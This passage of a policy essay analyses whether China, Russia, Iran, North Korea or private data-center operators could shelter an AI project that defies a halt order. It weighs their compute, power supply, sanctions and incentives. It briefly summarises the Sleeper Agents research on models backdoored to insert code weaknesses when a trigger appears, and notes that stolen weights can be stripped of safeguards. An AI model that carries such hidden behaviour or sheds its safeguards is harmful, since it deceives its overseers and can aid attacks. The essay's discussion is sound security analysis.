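China's great advantage is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's enormous expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the gap. But its chips need more power for the same computing capacity. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of IT power, while Colossus 2 gets about 1,180. Horinger has also cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, roughly four times the projected figure for Stargate UAE, which will use newer chips.

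Huawei can't easily make up the difference by producing more. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of compute at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Its main limit now is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. More memory would only partly help, because the performance of each chip is becoming a limit too. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

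A foreign project would have to compete with Chinese companies for chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, can't buy the compute it needs. China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Beijing could gather enough for a serious training run, but only by taking machines away from Chinese laboratories. The laboratories' owners would presumably object, and some of them have more influence in Beijing than a project fleeing the United States would.

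Running an existing model would be much easier. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, which already handle a substantial part of the model's traffic (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). Engineers would still have to adapt an American model to Huawei's hardware, but that used to be a bigger obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, whereas Shan and Patel now call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027.

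### The American chips China may buy

China could add to its supply by importing more American chips. In January 2026 the United States stopped presuming it would refuse export licences for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 and began judging applications case by case. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), caps shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must prevent prohibited users from using them over the internet.

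The last condition could matter to a fleeing project. If Washington put the project on a trade blacklist, a Chinese company that let it use H200s might be breaking the promises it made to get the chips. The company could then lose future licences.

Buying three million H200s in one year would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. That is between two and three times the compute of Colossus 2. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry. A threat to stop selling them would therefore have little effect, at least until Chinese companies started buying.

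### Would either side trust the other?

Chinese security officials are suspicious even of American hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A foreign laboratory would presumably worry these officials far more, because its staff might include spies and its model might have hidden behaviors.

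Testing an American model would not entirely rule out hidden behavior. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. Chinese officials could examine an American model on isolated machines, but they would have good reason to keep it out of ministries and the army.

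The American staff would also have doubts about moving to China. Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, and many people at American laboratories believe they are working to keep China from getting ahead. A researcher who thinks a halt order is foolish may still consider it treason to take the work to China.

Their host could also use them as leverage against other governments. In December 2018 China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, days after Canada arrested a Huawei executive at Washington's request. It released them in September 2021, when the executive went home. China also widened its espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security, and an AI researcher who phoned former colleagues about work could easily be accused of breaking it.

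Edward Snowden's case suggests that China may not want famous fugitives. Snowden, a contractor who leaked American intelligence secrets, was in Hong Kong when the United States asked for his arrest in June 2013. Hong Kong's government said the request did not fully meet its legal requirements and let him fly to Moscow. Xi had held his first summit with President Obama earlier that month, and Beijing probably did not want a long quarrel over one man. Relations are worse now, and a frontier model may be worth more than Snowden's knowledge, but China had a chance to shelter someone Washington badly wanted and was apparently content to let him leave.

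### Registration and recruitment

China's rules on AI models would restrict what a sheltered project could sell more than what it could research. Since August 2023, national measures have required the output of generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt organizations that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public. A project could therefore train a model in China without registering it, if the government otherwise approved, but it would have to retrain the model to change its political answers before it could earn much from Chinese consumers.

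Beijing's approval would matter more than where the company is registered. After the Manus case, Beijing is unlikely to let a valuable AI company choose its investors or move abroad freely.

China has plenty of experience recruiting scientists. Its best-known program, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2017, according to a 2019 US Senate staff report. Most were Chinese scientists working abroad. In *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang (2023) found that recruits to the program's branch for younger scientists were good but generally not among the very best before they returned. Once in China, they published more than comparable scientists who had stayed abroad, mainly because they had more money and larger teams.

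That result is only moderately encouraging for a fleeing AI team. China could give the team money and assistants, but AI researchers also need chips, which are scarcer there than in America. The program also attracted people who were free to leave again, while a fugitive's move would be much harder to reverse.

Some individual recruits have been extremely valuable. Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer who had worked at the chipmaker TSMC and then Samsung, became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, in 2017. Two years later SMIC began mass production with its most advanced process yet. SMIC already had machines and engineers, and needed someone who knew how to get more out of them.

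### Why Beijing might prefer the weights

China's AI companies are in a similar position. They already have offices, managers and customers, so a whole American company would mostly bring things they don't need. They lack compute, which the company could not bring, and perhaps a few months of technical progress. The weights and a handful of engineers who understood the training methods would supply most of that progress.

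A small group would also be less likely to provoke American punishment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights and a few engineers are worth 30 to Beijing, the whole company is worth 45, and punishment would do 60 worth of damage in either case. If the company's public arrival had an 80% chance of bringing punishment, the expected loss would be 48 and Beijing would refuse. If the small group's quiet arrival had a 30% chance, the expected loss would be 18 and Beijing would gain a net 12. The company would have to be worth more than 60 to be the better choice.

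The example may understate the danger of sheltering a company openly. If Washington had stopped a project because it feared a catastrophe, it would see a rival take over work it considered too dangerous for Americans to do. It might suspect Beijing of planning the escape and assume that the Chinese army would get the model, whatever Beijing said about civilian research.

Sabotage, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect between great powers, would then become tempting. But China has nuclear weapons, and it might treat a cyberattack on an important data center as the start of a larger conflict. Neither government could be sure how far the other would go. Such a crisis could harm Beijing much more than losing a few tariff cuts, which is another reason for it to prefer a quiet arrangement or none.

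### A halt ordered by Washington alone

If Washington stopped one company and let its competitors continue, Beijing would have reason to want the company's knowledge, because American laboratories would still be ahead and the weights might help Chinese developers catch up. China would most likely welcome individual researchers, deny having any stolen weights, and offer to discuss the matter through diplomatic channels.

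China would gain more from a halt on every American laboratory than from sheltering one project, and sheltering one might put that gain at risk. Chinese developers could catch up by continuing to work while the Americans waited. If an American company reappeared in Shanghai, opponents of the halt in Washington could say that the halt had only moved the work to China, and the president might cancel it. China would then have one more company, but the other American laboratories would be back at work. It would do better to leave the halt alone and perhaps accept a copy of the weights in secret.

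The current administration seems unlikely to give China this opportunity. Bessent said in November that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. An administration that believes this would be reluctant to halt its whole industry unless Beijing did something similar.

### A halt agreed with Beijing

China would have much less reason to shelter an American project if it had agreed to stop its own. Chinese laboratories would want to know why foreigners could continue when they could not. Sheltering one project would also risk the whole agreement, because Washington could resume its own work if it found out, and it has more compute than China.

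If China had agreed to a halt, it might still be tempted to cheat, but it would hardly need Americans to do so. Chinese researchers would be easier to keep quiet than foreigners whose families and government were looking for them. China would therefore probably send an American team home, or at least keep it away from any large computer. The model's weights are harder to account for, since Beijing could return the researchers and keep a copy.

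The two governments are a long way from such an agreement. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, they agreed to start talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first round in September, even though Trump was then publicly rejecting guardrails for AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators now coordinate AI issues on both sides and will probably concentrate on practical matters such as export controls and the governance of models.

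When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Xi told Trump that they could work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthrough, but said analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

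Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would let the two sides share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety limits. Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in every major military decision that uses AI. This was the clearest commitment, but it would not stop anyone from training a model.

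The incident channel might still be useful if a project fled. Washington could quickly tell Beijing which people and weights were missing and why it thought the model was dangerous, before either military drew its own conclusions. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to report. Adding the escape of a halted project to the incidents it covers would be a modest request, far easier to agree on than a halt.

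Chinese suspicion would make the larger bargain difficult. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators in China said Washington wanted the September talks because it feared China was winning, and they expected more American controls to follow. Many of them would presumably see a proposed joint halt as another attempt to hold China back.

### A Chinese laboratory fleeing to America

If Beijing issued the halt order, the United States would seem the natural host. It has most of the world's AI compute, and it could resist Chinese pressure better than Singapore did. A Chinese team would also find colleagues with similar backgrounds there, since about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, according to the research group MacroPolo. Most Chinese researchers seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2025 that of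 100 leading Chinese researchers working in America in 2019, 87 were still there.

Getting out of China would be the hard part. China stopped the founders of Manus from leaving over a sale to Meta, and it would surely do the same to researchers who defied a halt order. Even before the Manus case, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

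American security agencies would want to know whether Beijing had sent any of those who got through. The United States requires licences for advanced chips going to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so the team would have to cut its ties to its old company before it could rent much compute. The United States would also learn less from them than China would from an American team, because its own laboratories are ahead. It might take them in mainly to keep them from working for anyone else, as it did with some German scientists after 1945.

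Chinese developers also have less need to take model weights abroad. Many of them publish their models for anyone to download, and a halt order could not recall those copies. If a team in Hangzhou were ordered to stop, its published model might already be running in California.

It is more plausible that a few Chinese researchers would flee to the United States than that an American company would flee to China. The researchers would have better chips there and probably more freedom, and some would have friends to hire them. But they would most likely take jobs at American laboratories and leave their old project behind, so China might lose its researchers without the United States becoming a compute haven. It may be just as plausible that American model weights would reach China, since one person could bring them and Chinese engineers could continue the work.

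## Could Russia, Iran or North Korea host one?

Russia, Iran and North Korea could defy a halt order at less risk than China, because the United States and its partners have already imposed most of the sanctions they can on all three. But those sanctions also keep out the chips that a fleeing project would need, so these states, like the isolated host in the earlier invented example, have little to offer it.

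Russia may have more to lose than Iran or North Korea by sheltering a project. President Trump agreed in October 2026 to import Russian diesel, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). If Russia hopes for more such deals, it could lose them by sheltering a project, or ask for them in return for handing one over.

### How much compute does Russia have?

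The internet company Yandex owns the three most powerful supercomputers that Russia has disclosed. The largest, Chervonenkis, has 1,592 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to Yandex's *Supercomputers*, and the second-largest has 1,088, according to ICT.Moscow's *Galushkin* (2021). Together, these two have about as much computing power as 850 H100s.

National figures are rougher. In www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025), a vice president of the telecoms company Rostelecom estimated that Russian data centers had about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work. He thought the market would need 70,000 by 2030. The table generously counts all 10,000 as H100s.

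| Compute | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex's two largest supercomputers | 850 | 0.06% |
| All Russian data centers, early 2025 | 10,000 at most | 0.7% |
| Russia's estimated need by 2030 | 70,000 | 4.7% |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 100% |

Secret machines and recent smuggling could raise the Russian total. Jamestown's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a Russian computer, unveiled in December 2025, that can hold 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which are banned from export to Russia. Russia would need about 74,000 of these computers to match Colossus 2.

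Moscow's Gaidar Institute is more optimistic. Its *The U.S. and China have formed a duopoly* (2026) calls Russia a "secondary AI power" because its cloud companies have about as many clusters with AI chips as those of Singapore or Japan. But that comparison ignores the clusters' size.

Russia has its own AI models, including GigaChat from Sberbank, the country's largest bank. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in September that Russian models were about half a year behind Chinese ones because they lacked compute, according to Компьютерра's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026). Jamestown estimates that Russia is three to five years behind China and the United States. Gref was talking about his own product, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

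Russia can't make the AI chips it needs. It hopes to master 28-nanometer production, a technology from 2011, by 2030, according to Jamestown. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* gives the target as 65 nanometers, which is even older technology. Sberbank would like to buy Chinese processors, but Huawei already has huge orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Sberbank's CEO, Herman Gref, discussed this in China in May without a clear result, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026).

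### Cheap power and drone strikes

Russia's main attractions are cheap energy and a cold climate. www1.ru's *Russia can earn billions from data center services exports* (2026) describes hopes of serving foreign AI projects from Siberia and the Far East. Yet President Vladimir Putin told an AI conference in November that shortages of electricity and power grids were holding Russia back. Both can be true, because Siberia's spare power is of little use to a data center near Moscow.

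Russia has no site ready for a frontier project. Cloud.ru, a large cloud provider, leases a total of 56.1 MW, according to www1.ru's *30 Billion for Clouds* (2026). That is less than a twentieth of the IT power at Colossus 2. TechCentral.ie reports that data-center construction in Russia fell by more than 41% between May 2023 and May 2026.

The war in Ukraine has made existing Russian data centers dangerous places to keep computers. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centers, Sberbank's AI hub and a site serving the social network VKontakte. These sites held about 11% of Russia's data-center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) quoted specialists who were convinced that the strikes had seriously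 damaged Yandex's computing capacity and warned that soot could have reached the supercomputers' circuit boards. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) later reported Yandex's statement that all three supercomputers were unharmed and had been moved somewhere safer. Even if Yandex is right, the strikes took the machines out of service for weeks.

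After the strikes, Putin signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centers abroad if the security services agree. Kazakhstan is an obvious place for them to look. One of its banks, Freedom Holding, is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At eight chips per server, that would be up to 2,400 chips, nearly as many as in Yandex's two largest machines combined, and each chip is several times faster. But Kazakhstan gets these chips from an American company, so it would risk its own supply by renting them to a project that Washington had banned.

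### The engineers who left

Russia has many good programmers, but its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 drove a lot of them abroad. That December, the digital minister said about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left during the year and not returned.

Yandex itself split in two because war, sanctions and political pressure made it impossible to keep its Russian and foreign businesses together. In February 2024 its Dutch parent company agreed to sell everything it owned in Russia, according to BTW Media's *Yandex Cloud and the margin politics of Russian compute*. The parent kept several foreign businesses and renamed itself Nebius. Arkady Volozh, who co-founded Yandex and had publicly called the invasion of Ukraine barbaric, now runs Nebius from the Netherlands.

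Nebius soon had better machines than the company it had left behind. In June 2025 it unveiled a supercomputer in Iceland with a peak performance of 338 petaflops, or quadrillion calculations a second (The Moscow Times, 2025). Chervonenkis has a measured performance of 21.5 petaflops. Peak figures are higher than measured ones, but the Iceland machine would still be roughly ten times as fast if both were rated the same way.

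Later that year Nebius agreed to supply Microsoft with computing power worth billions of dollars. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026), the economist Aleksei Kiselev argues that no company based in Russia could have won that contract, because of sanctions and because foreign companies don't want Russian agencies to see their data. A fleeing AI team would have the same worry about its data, and it could see from Nebius how much better Russian engineers had done outside Russia.

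### Iran after the war

Iran has less compute than Russia and a worse shortage of electricity. No reliable public count of its AI chips exists. Simorgh, a supercomputer it opened in 2021, started at 0.56 petaflops, about a fortieth the speed of Russia's Chervonenkis. In March 2025 the government showed a prototype of a national AI platform, which it said would keep working if Iran lost its internet connection. That would be useful in a crisis, but the platform is far from a frontier model.

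In the summer of 2025, before the latest war, Iran closed government offices in many provinces to save electricity. During blackouts in January 2021, the state electricity company also shut down a large cryptocurrency center in Kerman province run by a Chinese-Iranian company. A fleeing AI project might get higher priority, but it would compete with hospitals and homes for the same power.

American and Israeli attacks in 2025 and 2026 have presumably made the shortages worse, and a large data center running a banned American model would be an obvious target in any new fighting. Iran's own drones damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, so its leaders know how vulnerable such buildings are.

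Iran's treatment of its own technology companies would also deter a project. Kiselev describes how Iranian versions of Amazon and Uber grew quickly in the 2010s, when sanctions kept out foreign competitors. Members of the elite then seized the businesses, and many founders gave up.

### North Korea's motive

North Korean scientists publish some AI research. Hyuk Kim, who reviewed it in 2024 for the website 38 North, found work on detecting whether people wore masks properly, on nuclear reactor safety and on simulating battles. Some of it had foreign co-authors, including Chinese ones. So the country has people who understand the methods, but the research is little evidence of how many chips they have.

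North Korea's electricity supply alone probably rules out a frontier site. South Korea's statistics agency estimates that the North generated about 25 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, an average of roughly 2,850 MW. The Colossus 2 data center has 1,246 MW of IT power, 44% of that average before counting cooling.

North Korea has more reason than most states to want a frontier model, because it earns much of its foreign currency through cyber operations. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. At Stargate UAE's projected cost per H100-equivalent, that sum would pay for about 80,000 of them, if North Korea could find a seller.

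North Korean workers already use American models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, and that many seemed unable to do the work without it. Anthropic could ban their accounts, but it could not shut off a copy of the model running in Pyongyang.

### Running a model without being able to train one

None of the three could take in a whole frontier AI company, and none hosts a foreign company's frontier AI branch that it could protect. They could shelter a few people who bring copied weights, or take the weights alone, because running a trained model needs far less compute than training a new one.

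An invented example gives the scale. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights file) and its developer trains it on 80 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. For each token, training takes about six calculations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The whole run therefore takes

6 × 2 trillion × 80 trillion ≈ 10²⁷ calculations.

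If the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed, the run would take 19 days on Colossus 2. It would take nearly eight years on 10,000 H100s, and about 91 years on Yandex's two largest machines.

Running the finished model takes only two calculations per parameter for each token, and no corrections to the parameters. It would have to produce 240 trillion tokens to use as much computation as its training did. The minimum number of chips depends mostly on memory. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, and an A100 holds 80, so 25 chips could store them and 32 would leave some working space. Based on Chervonenkis's power consumption, 32 of these chips would draw about 12 kilowatts. North Korea could supply that much power, and Yandex's two largest machines could run about 80 copies at once.

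Thirty-two old chips would be slow and could serve only a few users. A government that wanted thousands of AI agents running continuously would need far more, and real frontier models may be larger than this one. Even so, the difference between 91 years and a few dozen chips is too large for these details to matter much.

Russian companies already run other countries' models routinely. On Yandex's AI platform, the company's own models processed 54% of tokens in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Chinese models from Alibaba and DeepSeek processed about 35%, and an OpenAI model that anyone can download processed 7.5%. Russian engineers could probably get a copied frontier model working too, though they would have no help or published software from its developer.

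These countries might not need Nvidia's chips. T1, a Russian IT company, tested more than 20 models on various processors and found that alternatives to Nvidia's sometimes ran them at less than half the cost, with answers of similar quality. However, it found no full replacement for Nvidia (Компьютерра, *Альтернативы NVIDIA уже выгоднее в отдельных ИИ-задачах, но не полная замена*, 2026).

This smaller case worries security analysts because whoever holds the weights gets the finished model without paying for its training. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND warned that hostile states would try hard to steal weights. A thief can also remove a model's safeguards with a little further training. The model could then help with cyberattacks or weapons research, with no company monitoring its users.

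A copied model would normally fall behind as developers released better ones. But if a halt order stopped every frontier laboratory, the copy might remain among the world's best for years. A wide halt would therefore make stolen weights more valuable to states that could not have produced them.

### Would anyone go?

Russia gave Edward Snowden asylum in 2013 and citizenship in 2022. That is better evidence of willingness to shelter an American fugitive than exists for almost any other possible host. But unlike Snowden, an AI researcher would want chips as well as a place to live.

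Most researchers would have strong reasons to refuse to move to Russia. Sanctions would make it hard to send money home, their workplace might be a target for drones, and former colleagues might despise them for helping Putin. Russia could also use them as bargaining chips. It arrested the American journalist Evan Gershkovich in 2023 and released him the next year in a prisoner exchange that brought home a Russian assassin. A researcher who had broken American law would be worth even more in a trade, because Washington would want to prosecute him.

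Iran and North Korea would attract even fewer people. Some emigrants might return to Iran for family reasons, but few would go there to continue frontier research. North Korea would probably get the weights but none of the staff, so its own engineers would have to run them.

### Would China use them, or protect them?

China could in principle supply the chips for a project in Russia and let Russia provide the land and power and take the blame, but it has little reason to. It has plenty of electricity and too few chips, so it doesn't need Russia's power and would be putting scarce processors in a country under drone attack. Chinese companies already use data centers in Siberia, partly because Russian law requires them to keep Russian users' personal data in the country, according to IntelliNews' *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub*.

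Beijing would gain only a little deniability by keeping a banned project in Russia, because Washington would ask where the chips came from and there are few possible sources. China would also have less control over the model than if it kept the weights at home.

China is more likely to protect such a host from further punishment than to equip one. It has long resisted sanctions severe enough to bring down the North Korean government, and it buys most of Iran's exported oil. But when the United States and Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, China condemned the attacks and did not send forces to stop them. If Beijing had agreed to a halt itself, it would have strong reason to help close a Russian or Iranian project. In Russia's case, it could do so simply by refusing to sell AI chips, since Russia has few other places to buy them.

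## Could private data-center owners shelter a project on their own?

A fleeing project might seek shelter from a private company instead of a government. Private companies own most of the world's AI chips, and one might rent to the project without telling anyone what its tenant was doing. Large companies such as Amazon and Microsoft have too much other business to risk, so the likelier candidates are smaller firms: neoclouds, and former cryptocurrency miners that are becoming neoclouds.

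### From bitcoin to AI

Electricity is Bitcoin miners' main running cost, so they signed contracts for large amounts of it in places where it was cheap. AI developers now want that power. Mining sites also come with land, transformers and buildings, which can save years of waiting for a grid connection.

Cryptocurrency-mining machines are useless for AI because their chips can do only one kind of calculation. Mining sites also lack the fast networks that let thousands of AI chips work on one model. Most cool their machines with fans, whereas the newest AI chips need liquid cooling.

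Switching from mining to AI is expensive. The Australian company IREN wrote off $638.8 million in the year to June 2026, mainly because it retired old mining machines to reuse their power supply and buildings for AI, according to The Energy Mag. IREN says its recent contracts bring in more than $20 million a year per megawatt of IT power and should repay the investment in about two years. That implies a cost of up to about $40 million per megawatt, or $2 billion for one of the 50 MW halls it is building in Texas.

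The business has changed quickly. From July to September 2026, IREN earned $200 million from AI and only $28 million from mining, although the two had been almost equal the quarter before (Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln*). TeraWulf, another former miner, got about 83% of its $76.2 million third-quarter revenue from leasing space for high-performance computing (EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales*, 2026).

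Cipher Digital is at an earlier and more difficult stage. Reiner (2026) reports in *Cipher Q3 Profit Rests on $127M Google Warrant Gain* that its revenue fell by 63% and that its third-quarter profit of $31.6 million depended on a $127.2 million paper gain on warrants linked to Google. Without that gain, it would have lost about $96 million.

One converted hall would not keep a project at the frontier. A 50 MW hall filled with chips like those planned for Stargate UAE would hold roughly 63,000 H100-equivalents, about 4% of Colossus 2. The hypothetical model that would take 19 days to train on Colossus 2 would take about 15 months there.

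### What happened when China banned mining

China's ban on bitcoin mining is the best natural experiment on moving computing to escape a government order. China announced the crackdown in May 2021, when it still led the world in mining. The bitcoin network's total computing power hit its low on June 27 and had nearly recovered by late December, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

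| Share of world bitcoin mining | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

The first two columns come from Rauchs (2021), *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, and the others from the Centre's later update. China's share was falling well before the ban, so the ban did not cause the whole shift. The estimates rely on data from a few mining pools (groups of miners who share their winnings), which covered about 37% of the network in the earlier data.

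China's reported share of zero for August is almost certainly wrong. The share jumped to 22% in September, and miners could hardly have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many had kept operating in secret and disguised their locations until they felt safer. If so, the August figures for some other countries are too high.

Bitcoin mining in China has recovered since the 2021 ban. At the end of October 2025, the country was back in third place with 14% of world mining, according to industry data in LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) attributes the return to cheap electricity and surplus data-center space in provinces such as Xinjiang. China has a powerful police force and had four years to enforce the ban, but it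 presumably cared less about bitcoin miners than a government would about an AI it considered dangerous.

### Kazakhstan's short welcome

Many of the miners who did leave went to Kazakhstan, which had cheap coal power and empty industrial buildings. The government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars since 2019 to attract the industry and hoped to collect $1.5 billion in taxes over five years, according to *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned* (McGregor, 2021).

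Electricity ran short within months. Demand grew by 8% in 2021, compared with the usual 1% or 2%, and parts of the country had rolling blackouts from July. In November President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev complained that Kazakhstan was second in the world for cryptocurrency mining but had seen practically no financial return. Foreign owners had kept most of the bitcoins, and the government estimated that illegal mines might be using up to twice as much power as registered ones.

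Kazakhstan began rationing crypto miners' electricity in October 2021 and cut them off in January 2022, after mass protests over fuel prices and corruption, Forkast reported. Legal miners moved about 30% of their equipment out of the country, according to a trade association quoted by Data Center Dynamics. A February 2023 law lets miners take power from the national grid only when there is a surplus (CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan's President Signs Legislation to Limit Energy Usage of Crypto Mining* (2023)). Miners now also need a licence.

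Kazakhstan's welcome to cryptocurrency miners lasted about eight months, although no foreign government was pressing it to close them down. China wanted the miners to stop using Chinese power and didn't ask its neighbors to shut them out. A host that sheltered an AI project would face the same domestic disputes over electricity and money, as well as allied pressure. It might be more patient if the project gave it something useful, which the miners never did.

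### Why an AI cluster would be harder to move

Bitcoin miners could flee because their work needs little except machines and electricity. A miner could ship the machines anywhere, plug them in and start, as Pulitzer Center's *Bitcoin Mining Was Booming in Kazakhstan. Then It Was Gone* (2023) describes. Some miners housed the machines in shipping containers. Each machine works independently, so a miner who got half of them across the border kept half the income.

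Chips that are training a large model have to exchange results constantly, so half a cluster without its network would be of little use for training. To move a cluster, the owner would need a new building with liquid cooling and enough power in one place, and engineers to reassemble it. The chips would also need an export licence, and a lender would probably have a claim on them. Cryptocurrency miners needed weeks or months to move, and I expect a large AI cluster would take at least several months even if every government approved.

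Running a finished model is much more like cryptocurrency mining than training one is. Each copy can work independently on a small group of chips, so a project could lose most of its machines and still keep some copies running.

### Who runs the data centers outside America

A project that can't move its cluster abroad needs an owner who already has one there. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 775 existing and planned data-center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They recorded who ran each site or provided its cloud services, and weighted the projects by investment because few owners publish their computing capacity.

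| Operator | Share of all investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic (not Chinese) | 11% | 19% |
| Unknown | 36% | 25% |

American companies run about three-quarters of the investment for which the operator is known. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf's largest projects, and they undercount China. Richardson and colleagues also found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips were disclosed.

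The American-run sites would be poor shelter from an American halt order. About 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, and if American companies run 48% of that too, non-American operators there have only about 9% of the world total.

This also limits what a host government can promise. A minister might offer a project the use of a data center in the capital, but the American company that runs it could switch the machines off. The government could send police to seize the building, but it would then need its own engineers, and perhaps software and spare parts from the country it had defied. Richardson and colleagues suggest that some governments may accept foreign operators anyway because they want a data center that works. Countries that insist on local control may get slower or smaller projects. Of the projects in the review, 12% had met serious setbacks.

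A government that wants to be able to refuse a halt order would therefore need local operators and trained staff well before any project arrived. Without them, it would depend on a foreign operator being willing to break the law of its home country.

### What an owner would gain and lose

A halted project could attract an owner because a client with nowhere else to go may pay more. At IREN's prices, a 50 MW hall earns about $1 billion a year. If a halted project paid double, the owner would collect an extra $250 million in three months. Nothing suggests that IREN or the other companies named here would accept such an offer.

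IREN has $20.3 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026). If a fifth of that were profit, sheltering the project would put about $4 billion at risk. About a 6% chance of losing that profit would cancel out the extra $250 million, even before counting fines or prison for the managers. The project might also be unable to pay, since its home state would try to freeze its money.

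Debt gives lenders a say in the decision. The investment firms Blue Owl and PIMCO led a $2.4 billion loan to IREN, at 9% interest, that pays for 90% of the chips at one of its Canadian sites. A separate $3.6 billion loan, at 6%, finances chips for Microsoft. Lenders with this much money in the hardware would have strong reason to object to a banned tenant. So would the shareholders of a listed company, because its shares could collapse the day the news came out.

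The owner would also need a chip maker for its next order, and might lose it on suspicion alone, as Megaspeed lost Nvidia.

These risks deter a healthy company much more than a failing one. If an owner has an empty hall, a loan payment due next month and no legal customer, its shareholders will get nothing if it goes bankrupt, so they might gamble on a client they would otherwise refuse. Some Southeast Asian operators may be in this position after losing Chinese tenants. But lenders would be watching such a company closely and might take the chips before the project had used them for long.

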